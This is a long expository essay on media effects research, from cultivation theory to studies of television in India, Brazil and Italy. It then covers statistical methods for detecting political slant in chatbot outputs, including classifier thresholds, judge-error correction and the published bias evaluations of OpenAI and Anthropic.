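An association of 0.107 could reflect a large social change. If it is causal and roughly linear, a person whose viewing rises by one standard deviation (SD) will move about 0.1 SD closer to the beliefs television presents, a change few people would notice in themselves. If everyone's viewing rises by that much, the whole distribution of beliefs moves by 0.1 SD. If that distribution is bell-shaped, the share of people above the old midpoint goes from 50% to 54%. In an electorate of 100 million, that is 4 million more people on one side of a question. The proportional change is larger at the extreme, where the share more than two SDs above the old average goes from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

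The true association could also be stronger than the surveys suggest. Valkenburg and Peter argue that poor measures of exposure are an important reason why media effects look small. If half of the variation in people's reported viewing is random error, surveys will measure a true correlation of 0.15 as about 0.11. An average can also hide differences between people, since a correlation near 0.1 could mean that television influences everyone slightly, or that it influences a minority a good deal and everyone else not at all.

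On the other reading, television did nothing and the association comes entirely from confounding, where a third variable is related to both viewing and beliefs. The confounding can be surprisingly weak. If living in a poor neighbourhood has a correlation of 0.33 with viewing and 0.33 with fear, then viewing and fear will have a correlation of 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11, even if nobody learned anything from television. Two unrelated background characteristics would produce nearly the same result if each had a correlation of only 0.23 with both viewing and fear, and correlations of that size are ordinary.

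Researchers can control for such characteristics only as well as they measure them. If 30% of the variation in a survey's measure of income is error, controlling for income removes only about 70% of the confounding that income causes. When an association shrinks under controls but doesn't disappear, as with the one between viewing and Gerbner's index of danger, the remainder could be television's influence or confounding that the controls missed.

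Pooling 406 samples does not solve this problem. Averaging tends to cancel chance errors, which differ from sample to sample, but it does not remove a bias that most samples share. Researchers call the statistic an "effect size" whether or not anything had an effect.

### Why surveys could not settle the cause

Beliefs may influence viewing, which is known as reverse causation. Someone who is afraid to go out after dark will spend more evenings at home and so have more time to watch television. Anxious people may also choose crime dramas to learn how to cope with danger. In either case, heavy viewers would be more fearful than light viewers even if television did not make them fearful.

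Following the same people over time helps show whether viewing leads to fear or fear leads to viewing, because later fear can't have caused earlier viewing. But Potter found that cultivation researchers usually questioned a new sample each time instead of returning to the same viewers. When Gerbner's team did follow a group of schoolchildren, they found signs of influence in both directions. Even this kind of study can be wrong about the cause if a third variable affects both viewing and fear. For instance, a family's move to a rougher area might first keep the children indoors watching television and later frighten them.

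Neighbourhood crime explained the association between viewing and fear in Doob and Macdonald's Toronto sample as a whole, but later evidence suggests it can't explain every such association. *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime* draws on two national survey datasets and a survey of over 2,300 Philadelphia residents. People who watched local television news were more afraid of crime, independently of local crime rates. However, local news covers real crimes in the viewer's own city, so this finding is quite different from Gerbner's claim that years of watching mostly fictional violence make the world seem mean. Fearful people may also have more reason to follow the local news.

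The hardest problem for cultivation research is the lack of a proper control group. An experimenter can keep half of the participants from watching a single programme, but cannot keep them from watching television altogether, especially for twenty years. Surveys also include few people with little exposure to television, since even a light viewer who watches an hour a day sees 365 hours a year.

If an hour a day were enough to have the full effect, television could have made the entire population half a standard deviation more fearful without producing any correlation between viewing and fear. A survey can therefore miss a large effect, and it can also find a correlation of 0.1 when there is no effect.

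### Villages that got cable at different times

Television didn't reach every place at once, and economists have used the delays to construct the missing control group. The method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, 60% of women in some villages want their next child to be a son. Cable television arrives, and a year later the figure is 50%. Over the same year, it falls from 58% to 55% in villages that still have no cable. The estimated effect of cable is

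(50 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −7 percentage points

This calculation compares each village with its own past, so permanent differences between the villages do not affect the result. Changes that affect all villages equally do not affect it either. The main assumption is that, without cable, opinion would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

A result of this kind shows a media effect, which is any change that a medium causes. Cultivation is the narrower claim that people's beliefs move towards the picture of the world that programmes present. In Gerbner's version, the cause is total viewing over a long period.

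Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, applied the method to rural India. They used a survey that followed 2,700 households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. During that time 21 villages got cable, 91 had it throughout, and 68 never had it. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer a son, and they had more say in household decisions.

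Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran Jensen and Oster's analysis with the original data and code. They got mostly the same results, but some were fragile. Interviewers had asked women whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. With cable, women accepted beating in 0.16 fewer situations on average. Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions, and without that question the fall was 0.11 and only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations hardly changed. Among women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample, cable had almost no effect on tolerance of violence or on autonomy.

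Iversen and Palmer-Jones also doubt the speed of the change. Attitudes seemed to shift in the same year cable arrived, and women in homes without a television reported more autonomy too. These women may have watched at a neighbour's house or talked to people who had watched. But something else may have changed in those villages at about the same time, and difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of cable from the effect of another change that comes with it. Only 21 villages got cable during the study, so it had little power to detect modest effects, and its significant results are more likely than usual to be false positives or exaggerations.

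The Indian evidence points to a media effect, but less securely than Jensen and Oster first reported. It doesn't test cultivation, because the survey didn't record which programmes the women watched, so we can't tell whether their answers moved towards what those programmes showed.

### Small families in Brazilian soap operas

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, analysed the content of the programmes themselves. Rede Globo, the network that makes nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*, began broadcasting in 1965 and reached different parts of the country in different years. In 115 novelas from its two most popular time slots, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one. At 1970 birth rates, by contrast, the average Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children.

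La Ferrara and colleagues compared birth rates in 3,475 areas before and after the Globo signal arrived, and then the yearly chance that individual women gave birth. In the published version of their paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), they estimate that the signal lowered a woman's probability of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Over twenty years, that adds up to one fewer birth for every ten women. On these estimates, Globo accounts for about 7% of the fall in Brazilian fertility.

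Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which weakens the objection that Globo expanded first into areas where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues also tested this objection. They found that fertility began to fall only after Globo arrived, and that an area's current birth rate was unrelated to whether Globo would arrive later or was present in neighbouring areas.

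Several findings suggest that the novelas mattered, not just having a television on in the evening. A second network, SBT, relied on imported Mexican and American shows, and its arrival had no significant effect on fertility. This comparison is only suggestive, because a significant effect for one network and a non-significant one for another don't establish that the two effects differ. Globo's effect was also stronger for women close in age to that year's main female characters. The chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included a main character from that year's novelas was 33% with Globo's signal and 8.5% without it. The names are good evidence that people paid attention to the stories, but weaker evidence that they took their ideas about family size from them.

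In Brazil, the effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, whereas the Indian replication found almost no effect among women without education. Access may explain the difference. Women with no education in the Indian villages were much less likely to watch television, while Brazilians of all classes watched the eight o'clock novela.

The Brazilian study comes closest of these to supporting cultivation. Families in the programmes differed measurably from real ones, and people who could receive the programmes became more like the families shown. However, the cause seems to be one genre on one network, whereas Gerbner would have expected television as a whole to matter. The study also measures behaviour rather than belief, because the census recorded how many children women had but not how many they thought a family should have.

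### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

In Italy, entertainment television affected politics. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied Mediaset, the private network that Silvio Berlusconi built up in the early 1980s. By 1985 about half of the population could get a good signal, and by 1990 nearly everyone could. In those years, 63% of Mediaset's airtime was light entertainment and 27% was films. It had no newscasts until 1991, and Berlusconi decided to enter politics only about two years later.

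Signal strength depends partly on hills. Two neighbouring towns may be equally far from a transmitter, but one has a clear line to it and the other is behind a ridge. To isolate this accident of geography, the researchers estimated

vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal if the land were flat + controls

The second term accounts for distance from the transmitter and its power, so β reflects only the effect of obstacles. The controls include altitude, ruggedness, income and education, and the researchers compared towns in the same electoral district and local labour market. They also checked elections from 1976 to 1992, before Berlusconi's party existed, and found that signal strength did not predict how towns voted.

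In a regression without controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength in 1985 was associated with a vote share 2.85 percentage points higher for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, in 1994. With all the controls, the difference was 0.85 points. About 70% of the raw association therefore came from differences between the places, and simply comparing towns with good and bad reception would have overestimated the effect more than threefold.

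An effect of just under one point is still notable because Mediaset reached the early towns only about three years before the others on average. The effect also lasted for five elections, until 2008. It was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when they first got the channels, and these age groups watch the most television.

Durante and colleagues give different explanations for the two age groups. People who had grown up with Mediaset had lower scores in reading and arithmetic as adults and took less interest in politics, and Berlusconi's simple language appealed to voters like them. The older viewers had become attached to the channels and went on to watch Mediaset's newscasts, which favoured Berlusconi. Neither explanation is the one a cultivation researcher might expect, that game shows and films had taught viewers a view of the world that Berlusconi later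 shared. When Forza Italia lost its advantage in 2013, the early towns gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a populist party with different policies, which also suggests that viewers had not absorbed a particular ideology.

The Italian study is therefore strong evidence of a lasting media effect but weak evidence for cultivation. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, argue instead that Mediaset's main legacy was cultural, and that regulators concerned with pluralism should look at the values in entertainment as well as the news. If they are right, the case is closer to cultivation than Durante and colleagues suggest. Voting results alone can't decide between the two explanations, because both predict more votes for Berlusconi.

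### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

People who choose Fox News, a conservative American channel, differ from people who choose CNN in ways that no survey can fully measure, so comparing the two audiences reveals little about either channel's influence. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, addressed this problem by assigning viewers at random. They recruited regular Fox viewers who hardly ever watched CNN, 763 of them according to Fortune (2022). The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2022) reports that 92% identified as Republicans and that the group reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. In September 2020, the researchers offered more than 300 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly to check that they did. Those viewers averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week.

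The viewers who switched learned new information, and their attitudes became more moderate. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports or omits information depending on whether it helps the network's side. Viewers can end up with a lopsided picture even if everything the network broadcasts is accurate.

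Random assignment rules out reverse causation and leaves only chance differences between the groups. However, the experiment tested only what happens when committed Fox viewers replace some of their viewing with CNN for a month. It did not compare Fox with no television, and paid viewers who expect a quiz may watch more closely than ordinary viewers. The effect also seems to have been temporary. Broockman told The College Fix, a student news site, that participants returned to their old viewing habits and political beliefs once the payments stopped.

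This is clear evidence of a media effect, but it fits rather poorly with the original form of cultivation theory, which predicts people's beliefs from their total hours of viewing. The participants' beliefs changed because they watched a different channel, not because they watched more. This suggests that a researcher today needs to know what people watched as well as how much, though it doesn't refute Gerbner's account of the three-network era. The participants' return to their old beliefs fits a weaker version of the theory, in which a medium has to keep repeating a message to maintain its effect.

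### Why the design matters more than the sample size

Broockman and Kalla's experiment was small compared with the surveys Gerbner used. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it would usually find, was about 0.2 SD for a simple comparison of roughly 300 people with 460 others. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would lower this somewhat. A survey of 5,700 people can detect a correlation of 0.04, an effect less than half as large as 0.2 SD.

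The survey's extra precision does little to show whether television causes the difference. If television had no effect and confounding alone produced a correlation of 0.107, a survey of 680 people would still have an 80% chance of finding a significant association, and a survey of 6,800 would almost certainly find one. The larger survey would therefore make researchers more confident that television had an effect when it had none. A larger randomised experiment does give a closer estimate of the true effect, because random assignment removes confounding.

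Staggered arrival is a weaker substitute for random assignment, because researchers must assume that the early and late places would otherwise have changed in the same way. But it lets them study whole countries over decades, which no experimenter could afford to do. The number of places that switch matters more than the number of people interviewed, as the 21 Indian villages show. A chatbot company could combine the strengths of both methods by giving a new model to randomly chosen users some months before everyone else. Researchers would have to survey both groups before the second one got the new model, because after that there would be no control group.

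## Why do classifiers that judge one response at a time miss a slant?

Chatbot companies already use per-output classifiers to catch harmful responses. These classifiers work best when a single response can do the harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. They can miss a slant because most of the evidence for it lies in responses that contain nothing for a classifier to flag.

### What a threshold throws away

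Many classifiers score each response, for example on how far it favours one political party, and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the scores of a model's responses follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3 SD above the average. The classifier will flag about 13 of 10,000 responses. If the next version of the model leans slightly further, so that every score rises by 0.1 SD, the classifier will flag about 19, an increase that chance could easily produce.

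The scores themselves are strong evidence of a difference. The two averages differ by 0.1 SD, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/10,000) = 0.014 SD, so z is about 7. The table shows how the evidence changes with the threshold.

| Threshold | Flags in 10,000, old version | Flags in 10,000, new version | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 SD above the average | 13 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 2 SD above the average | 228 | 287 | 2.7 |
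| 1 SD above the average | 1,587 | 1,841 | 4.8 |
| At the average | 5,000 | 5,398 | 5.6 |
| None (compare average scores) | – | – | 7.1 |

The main problem is therefore where the threshold is set, rather than the use of yes-or-no labels. A threshold at the average preserves most of the evidence, but a company could hardly block half of its model's responses. With the threshold at 3 SD, the evaluator would need about 600,000 responses from each version to reach a z of 7.

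A classifier that flags responses more than 3 SD from the average in either direction does even worse. The shift raises the number of flagged responses only from 27 to 28, because the classifier loses nearly as many flags on one side as it gains on the other.

### Omission and frequency

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would miss some slants. In the invented example of the young hero, a classifier that flagged every story in which the hero stays at home would also flag half of the human-written stories. If the stories don't differ in any other way, no rule for judging them one at a time can do much better.

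Omission is similarly hard to detect, because an answer doesn't show what the model would have written about the other side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Asked to criticise Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to political authoritarianism. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole, criticised some particular laws and movements, and stressed how much Muslims differ from one another. A reviewer could defend either answer. The difference is visible only when the two are compared, which is why Phan and colleagues call such techniques "individually defensible" and the resulting bias "only detectable in aggregate".

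Their test gives a model the same request about two matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and an AI judge scores how differently the model treats them. Seven leading models scored between 25% and 47% for consistency of framing, where 100% would mean the judge found no difference in any pair. This score alone doesn't measure slant, because a model that was harsher about Reagan than Obama, and equally harsher about socialism than capitalism, would score low without leaning either way overall.

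Comparing responses to opposite requests also doesn't help when the slant lies in how often something appears. "Write a story about a young hero" has no opposite, so the evaluator has to collect many stories and count how often it appears.

### Why counting labels gives the wrong rate

An evaluator who does count will get the wrong number if the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers about immigration openly favour one side. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of these answers that it flags, is 70%. Its false-positive rate, the share of balanced answers that it flags by mistake, is 2%. Then

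observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

= 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.4%

More than half of the flags are mistakes. If the true rate rises from 2% to 3% in the next version, the observed rate rises only from 3.4% to 4.0%, so an increase of a half looks like an increase of a fifth. If the new version also writes in a style the classifier handles better, and the false-positive rate falls to 1.3%, the observed rate stays at 3.4% and shows no increase. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the error comes from the classifier, not the sample size.

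With these error rates, the classifier overcounts when the true rate is below about 6% and undercounts when it is above. A classifier is therefore most likely to overcount rare kinds of response.

Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

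For the first version, this is (0.0336 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.02, the true 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the same correction for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. To use it, the evaluator needs some responses labeled by people to estimate the judge's two error rates. The margin of error then has to include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as the usual sampling uncertainty.

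That margin can be wide for rare responses. If the evaluator checked the classifier on 500 slanted and 500 balanced answers, Lee and colleagues' formula would give the corrected 2% a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. With 5,000 balanced answers, the standard error would still be 0.4 points, too large to detect a rise from 2% to 3% reliably.

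*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a real task, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers' reports on a scientific paper were similar. In 164 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The corrected figures for 65,704 pairs depend on these error rates holding throughout. The estimated false-positive rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. This uncertainty matters much more if similar pairs are rare than if they are common.

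### When the correction makes things worse

The correction works even if the number of slanted responses changes, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the invented example, the false-positive rate fell to 1.3%, so an evaluator who reused the old error rates would wrongly correct the new version's 3.4% to 2% and report no change.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two real models. Fiedler had AI judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral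 Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the effect of that difference.

It is safer to label a random sample of each model's outputs by hand. Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining such a sample with the judge's labels for everything else:

estimate = hand-labelled rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

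Suppose a judge flags 3.4% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 3.5%, while human labellers find 2.1%. The estimate starts from the human figure and adds the difference between the judge's two figures, multiplied by a weight λ that determines how far to rely on the judge. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.1 + (3.4 − 3.5) = 2.0%. PPI++, a version of the method, chooses the λ that gives the smallest error. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true gap. No method could correct for a judge that was close to guessing.

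For the classifier in the immigration example, the best λ would be about 0.4. The judge's 10,000 labels would then reduce the error only about as much as hand-labelling a third more answers would, because a mediocre classifier adds little when what it looks for is rare.

The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by choosing which answers to label. Design-based supervised learning, a related method from social science, lets the evaluator label some kinds of text more often than others, as long as the probability of choosing each text is known. The method then weights each labelled text by the inverse of that probability. In the example, people could label all of the roughly 340 flagged answers and a random 660 of the rest. This would lower the standard error from 0.44 points for a simple random sample of 1,000 to about 0.3, because most of the slanted answers are flagged.

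### When the judge shares the slant

Hand labels also protect against an AI judge that has the same slant as the model under test. If both treat mildly left-leaning answers as neutral, the judge will score those answers zero, however many the evaluator collects. A second judge with the same slant won't reveal the problem.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three older models from different companies to score political answers from −100 (entirely right-leaning) to +100 (entirely left-leaning). The judges agreed closely, with agreement coefficients between 0.84 and 0.91. But they gave an answer written to be balanced an average score of +15.5, with little difference between their scores. Seven of the eight sets of results from tested models averaged between +25 and +39, so an offset of this size could account for roughly 40% to 60% of their apparent lean. The size of the offset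 is uncertain because the test used only one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned left. Still, the result shows that close agreement between judges does not guarantee that their zero point is correct.

Judges may also favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues' study of correlated errors found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) confirms that better models also share more of their errors, which weakens the case for using a panel of leading models as judges. Both results come from questions with right answers, and the problem could be larger or smaller for questions of values.

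Researchers often validate judges by correlating their scores with human ratings, and the results vary. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the median score of three AI judges correlated at 0.85 with the human consensus on 200 political responses, but the two fell on the same side of neutral only 80.5% of the time. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the correlation was 0.63 on 100 responses from the condition in which the judges disagreed most. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) calibrated a judge on expert labels and reached F1 scores of 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1.

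However, a correlation can't measure an offset. If the judges had placed every response a full point further left, the correlation would still be 0.85. A validation study should therefore also report the average difference between the judges' scores and the human ones.

Judges also differ in strictness. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four models rate articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, but they differed greatly in how often they rated articles neutral. The measured share of biased articles therefore depends heavily on the judge, while the comparison between the two encyclopedias is more reliable.

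Some disagreements between judges are about what neutrality means. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to label thousands of answers, and the two agreed on 93.9% of them. Agreement was lowest on climate change, at 88.6%, where the judges often differed over whether stating the scientific consensus as fact amounts to taking a position. More data won't settle that question, so the evaluator has to decide it in advance and write the decision into the judge's instructions.

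A few precautions reduce the risk. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used a judge from a company whose models it did not test, then repeated the scoring with a second company's model. It also had two people rate 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judges' scores. Finally, it hid the names of the countries in some responses, which made little difference to the judges' scores. Hiding names works well for countries but less well for policies, since an argument for gun control is recognisable without its label.

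### OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation that illustrates most of these problems. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five questions that range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

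- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

Each answer got a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any signs of political bias.

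That figure is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gives openly partisan answers, because a model that regularly told users how to vote would have produced a higher one. The figure is much weaker evidence about slant.

The 0.01% is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If 1% of responses concern politics, 0.01% of all responses equals 1% of the political ones, and if only 0.1% do, it equals 10%. In absolute terms, 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000.

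The true rate of biased responses also depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of biased responses it detects. Because the observed rate includes every biased response the grader detects, the true rate can't exceed the observed rate divided by the sensitivity. That limit would be about 0.014% if the grader detects 70% of biased responses, and 0.1% if it detects 10%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sensitivity, but it describes checking the grader's scores using reference answers that the company wrote to illustrate objectivity. Even those answers didn't score zero, so comparing a model's score with theirs would be more informative than comparing it with zero.

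A more basic limitation is that the scale doesn't distinguish left from right. An average score of 0.1 could come from a slant, with all the answers leaning the same way, or from answers whose leanings cancel out. Strongly charged liberal questions pulled answers away from objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did, which is the closest the results come to showing a direction. If the answers moved towards the user's side, the average over both kinds of question would lean slightly liberal, but the published scores don't show whether they did.

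GPT-5 thinking also graded its own answers and those of a closely related model. The improvement over older models may be real, but some of it could come from the grader scoring answers like its own more favorably. Hand-labeling a sample of answers from each model would help separate real improvement from grader bias.

People's ratings suggest a different conclusion from the production estimate. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues without telling them which model wrote each one. Default answers from GPT-5.4 and from the Claude, Gemini and Llama models won more approval, on average, from people on the liberal side of an issue than from people on the conservative side, but Grok's did not. When GPT-5.4 wrote answers with a paragraph for each side, the gap in approval was below 5% on average,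 which suggests that the larger gap for default answers wasn't simply due to conservatives trusting AI less.

This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate. Stray and colleagues tested a later model, used only contentious questions, and measured which side liked an answer more rather than whether it broke a rule. A model that almost never breaks the rules can still lean consistently in its responses about politics.

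OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated shortly before the American midterms, refers to the 2025 evaluation but adds no new figures.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares answers in pairs instead of grading each one alone. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request for an essay supporting a party's health policy and another for an essay supporting its opponent's. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and judges whether the model engaged with the two requests equally well. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair fails, even though the bullet points might pass on their own.

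The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The Claude grader placed two competitors slightly above Anthropic's own models, so it can't have favoured its own family very strongly. It agreed with GPT-5 as a grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic rightly takes this as a sign that the graders are consistent, but two models could also agree more than people do because they share a blind spot.

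According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when the graders disagreed, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex or one side got noticeably better arguments. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, so a model's score can depend on how strict the grader's standard of even-handedness is.

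The paired design deals with part of the omission problem, but the headline score doesn't show which side the failures favour. At 95%, about 68 of the 1,350 pairs fail, and the score is the same whether all 68 favour one party or 34 favour each. The score also doesn't show whether the pairs that pass lean slightly the same way. An evaluator could find out by giving each pair a positive or negative score, depending on which side got the better answer, and averaging. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders could do this. Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests are proprietary and opaque, which seems unfair to Anthropic's test.

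Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The company attributes the rise to more even treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. The number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the grader is still a Claude model, and the comparison depends on it making the same mistakes on both models' answers.

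The grader can also change. When Anthropic altered its grading software for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, the scores of earlier models moved slightly, although the models had not changed. OpenAI similarly warns that safety test scores from its older reports are generally not comparable with new ones. A trend line through published scores may therefore reflect changes in the grader. Regrading the old model's answers with the current grader solves this problem.

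### Averaging the scores of the same classifier

These failures come largely from how people use classifiers, since the evaluator chooses the threshold and decides whether to count flags. The same classifier can detect a slant if the evaluator keeps its continuous scores, averages them over many outputs and measures its errors against hand labels.

Averaging over many responses can make a judge useful even if it is unreliable on any single one. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at only 0.63 with human ratings, as in the sycophancy study, and its errors are random and equally common for both versions of a model. A true shift of 0.1 SD then appears as 0.063 SD in the judge's scores. With 10,000 outputs from each version, z falls from 7.1 to about 4.4, which is still strong evidence of a shift. The evidence would be weaker if some outputs shared a prompt, as in the stories example.

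Averaging does not remove errors that all the scores share. If a judge's scores are all off by the same 15 points, the error cancels when the evaluator compares two versions of a model, so it does little harm to a measurement of drift. But it biases a measurement of slant by the full 15 points unless the same judge also scores the baseline texts. An error that depends on style can also create false drift. If a judge rates longer answers as more liberal, its scores would shift left when a new version only wrote longer answers. Hand labels of responses from both versions would expose this error if the labelers come from both sides of the question.

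Averaging a classifier's scores also can't reveal a slant in something the classifier wasn't built to measure. A toxicity classifier's average score over 10,000 stories may be precise, but it doesn't show whether their heroes leave home.

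## Which outputs should be sampled, and what should they be compared with?

Audits of the same model can show a lean to the left, a lean to the right or no lean, depending on which outputs and which baseline the evaluator chooses. Gerbner's team could choose a sample easily, because the networks broadcast one schedule to everybody and a single week of it resembled the rest of the year. A chatbot writes what people ask for, so the evaluator has to choose the requests. Statisticians call the set of items that could be sampled the sampling frame.

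Suppose a model leans 0.30 SD to the left in essays, 0.05 SD to the left in summaries and 0.10 SD to the right in personal advice. An evaluator who collects equal numbers of each will report a slant of 0.08 SD to the left. If 10% of real requests are for essays, 60% for summaries and 30% for advice, the average lean of what users read is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 SD

An evaluator who collects only essays will overstate this tenfold.

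### Questionnaires

The easiest approach is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The model picks from fixed options, so the evaluator doesn't need a judge to score the answers, and human scores may already exist for comparison. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave two such questionnaires to eight models from six companies.

The Primals Inventory measures how strongly a person believes that the world is good, safe, enticing (full of interesting things) and alive (events have a purpose). It has 18 statements, such as "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place". Each has six response options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored 0 to 5. The researchers gave each model the whole inventory ten times, sending each statement in a new conversation.

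The human comparison group was 5,171 adults, whose published scores averaged 3.35 for good, 2.88 for safe, 3.83 for enticing and 3.01 for alive. The models' average was lower on all four scales, with the largest gap for alive and the smallest for enticing. One model, Claude Opus 5, came close to the human average on every scale except alive. Rewording all 18 statements changed the models' scale scores by only 0.15 points on average, so the result does not depend on the exact wording.

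Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Meta trained the base version only to predict text and trained the other further to act as an assistant. The base model scored within one SD of the human average for good, safe and alive. The assistant scored significantly lower on all three and fell outside that range. The two versions scored about the same for enticing. They suggest that safety training may teach a model to expect harm. This is plausible, but they compared only one pair of models and could not tell which part of the training was responsible. The base model also received the statements in a different format, which could account for some of the difference.

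The human baseline has weaknesses too. The 5,171 adults were volunteers, mostly American, and some of the statements suit people better than models. One is that events often seem to happen for the respondent's benefit. A model has no life that events could benefit, so "strongly disagree" may be an accurate answer rather than a sign of a bleak worldview. That statement belongs to the alive scale, where the gap was largest.

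The other questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, morality, politics and the purpose of life, with 119 possible positions. On 53 of these positions, the eight models agreed every time, either all choosing the position or all rejecting it. This shows that the models resemble one another, but it doesn't show that they have a slant, because no human scores exist for this questionnaire.

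### Do survey answers predict what a model writes?

A model that calls the world dangerous when choosing among six options may not write gloomier stories or more cautious advice. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether five small open models favour the same values in short choices and long answers. They had each model choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status, and calculated which values its choices favoured. They then had it write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma in order of preference, and used GPT-4o to label the values in each argument. The values a model favoured in its choices correlated only weakly with those it put first in its arguments. Correlations between long answers with different numbers of arguments were similarly weak.

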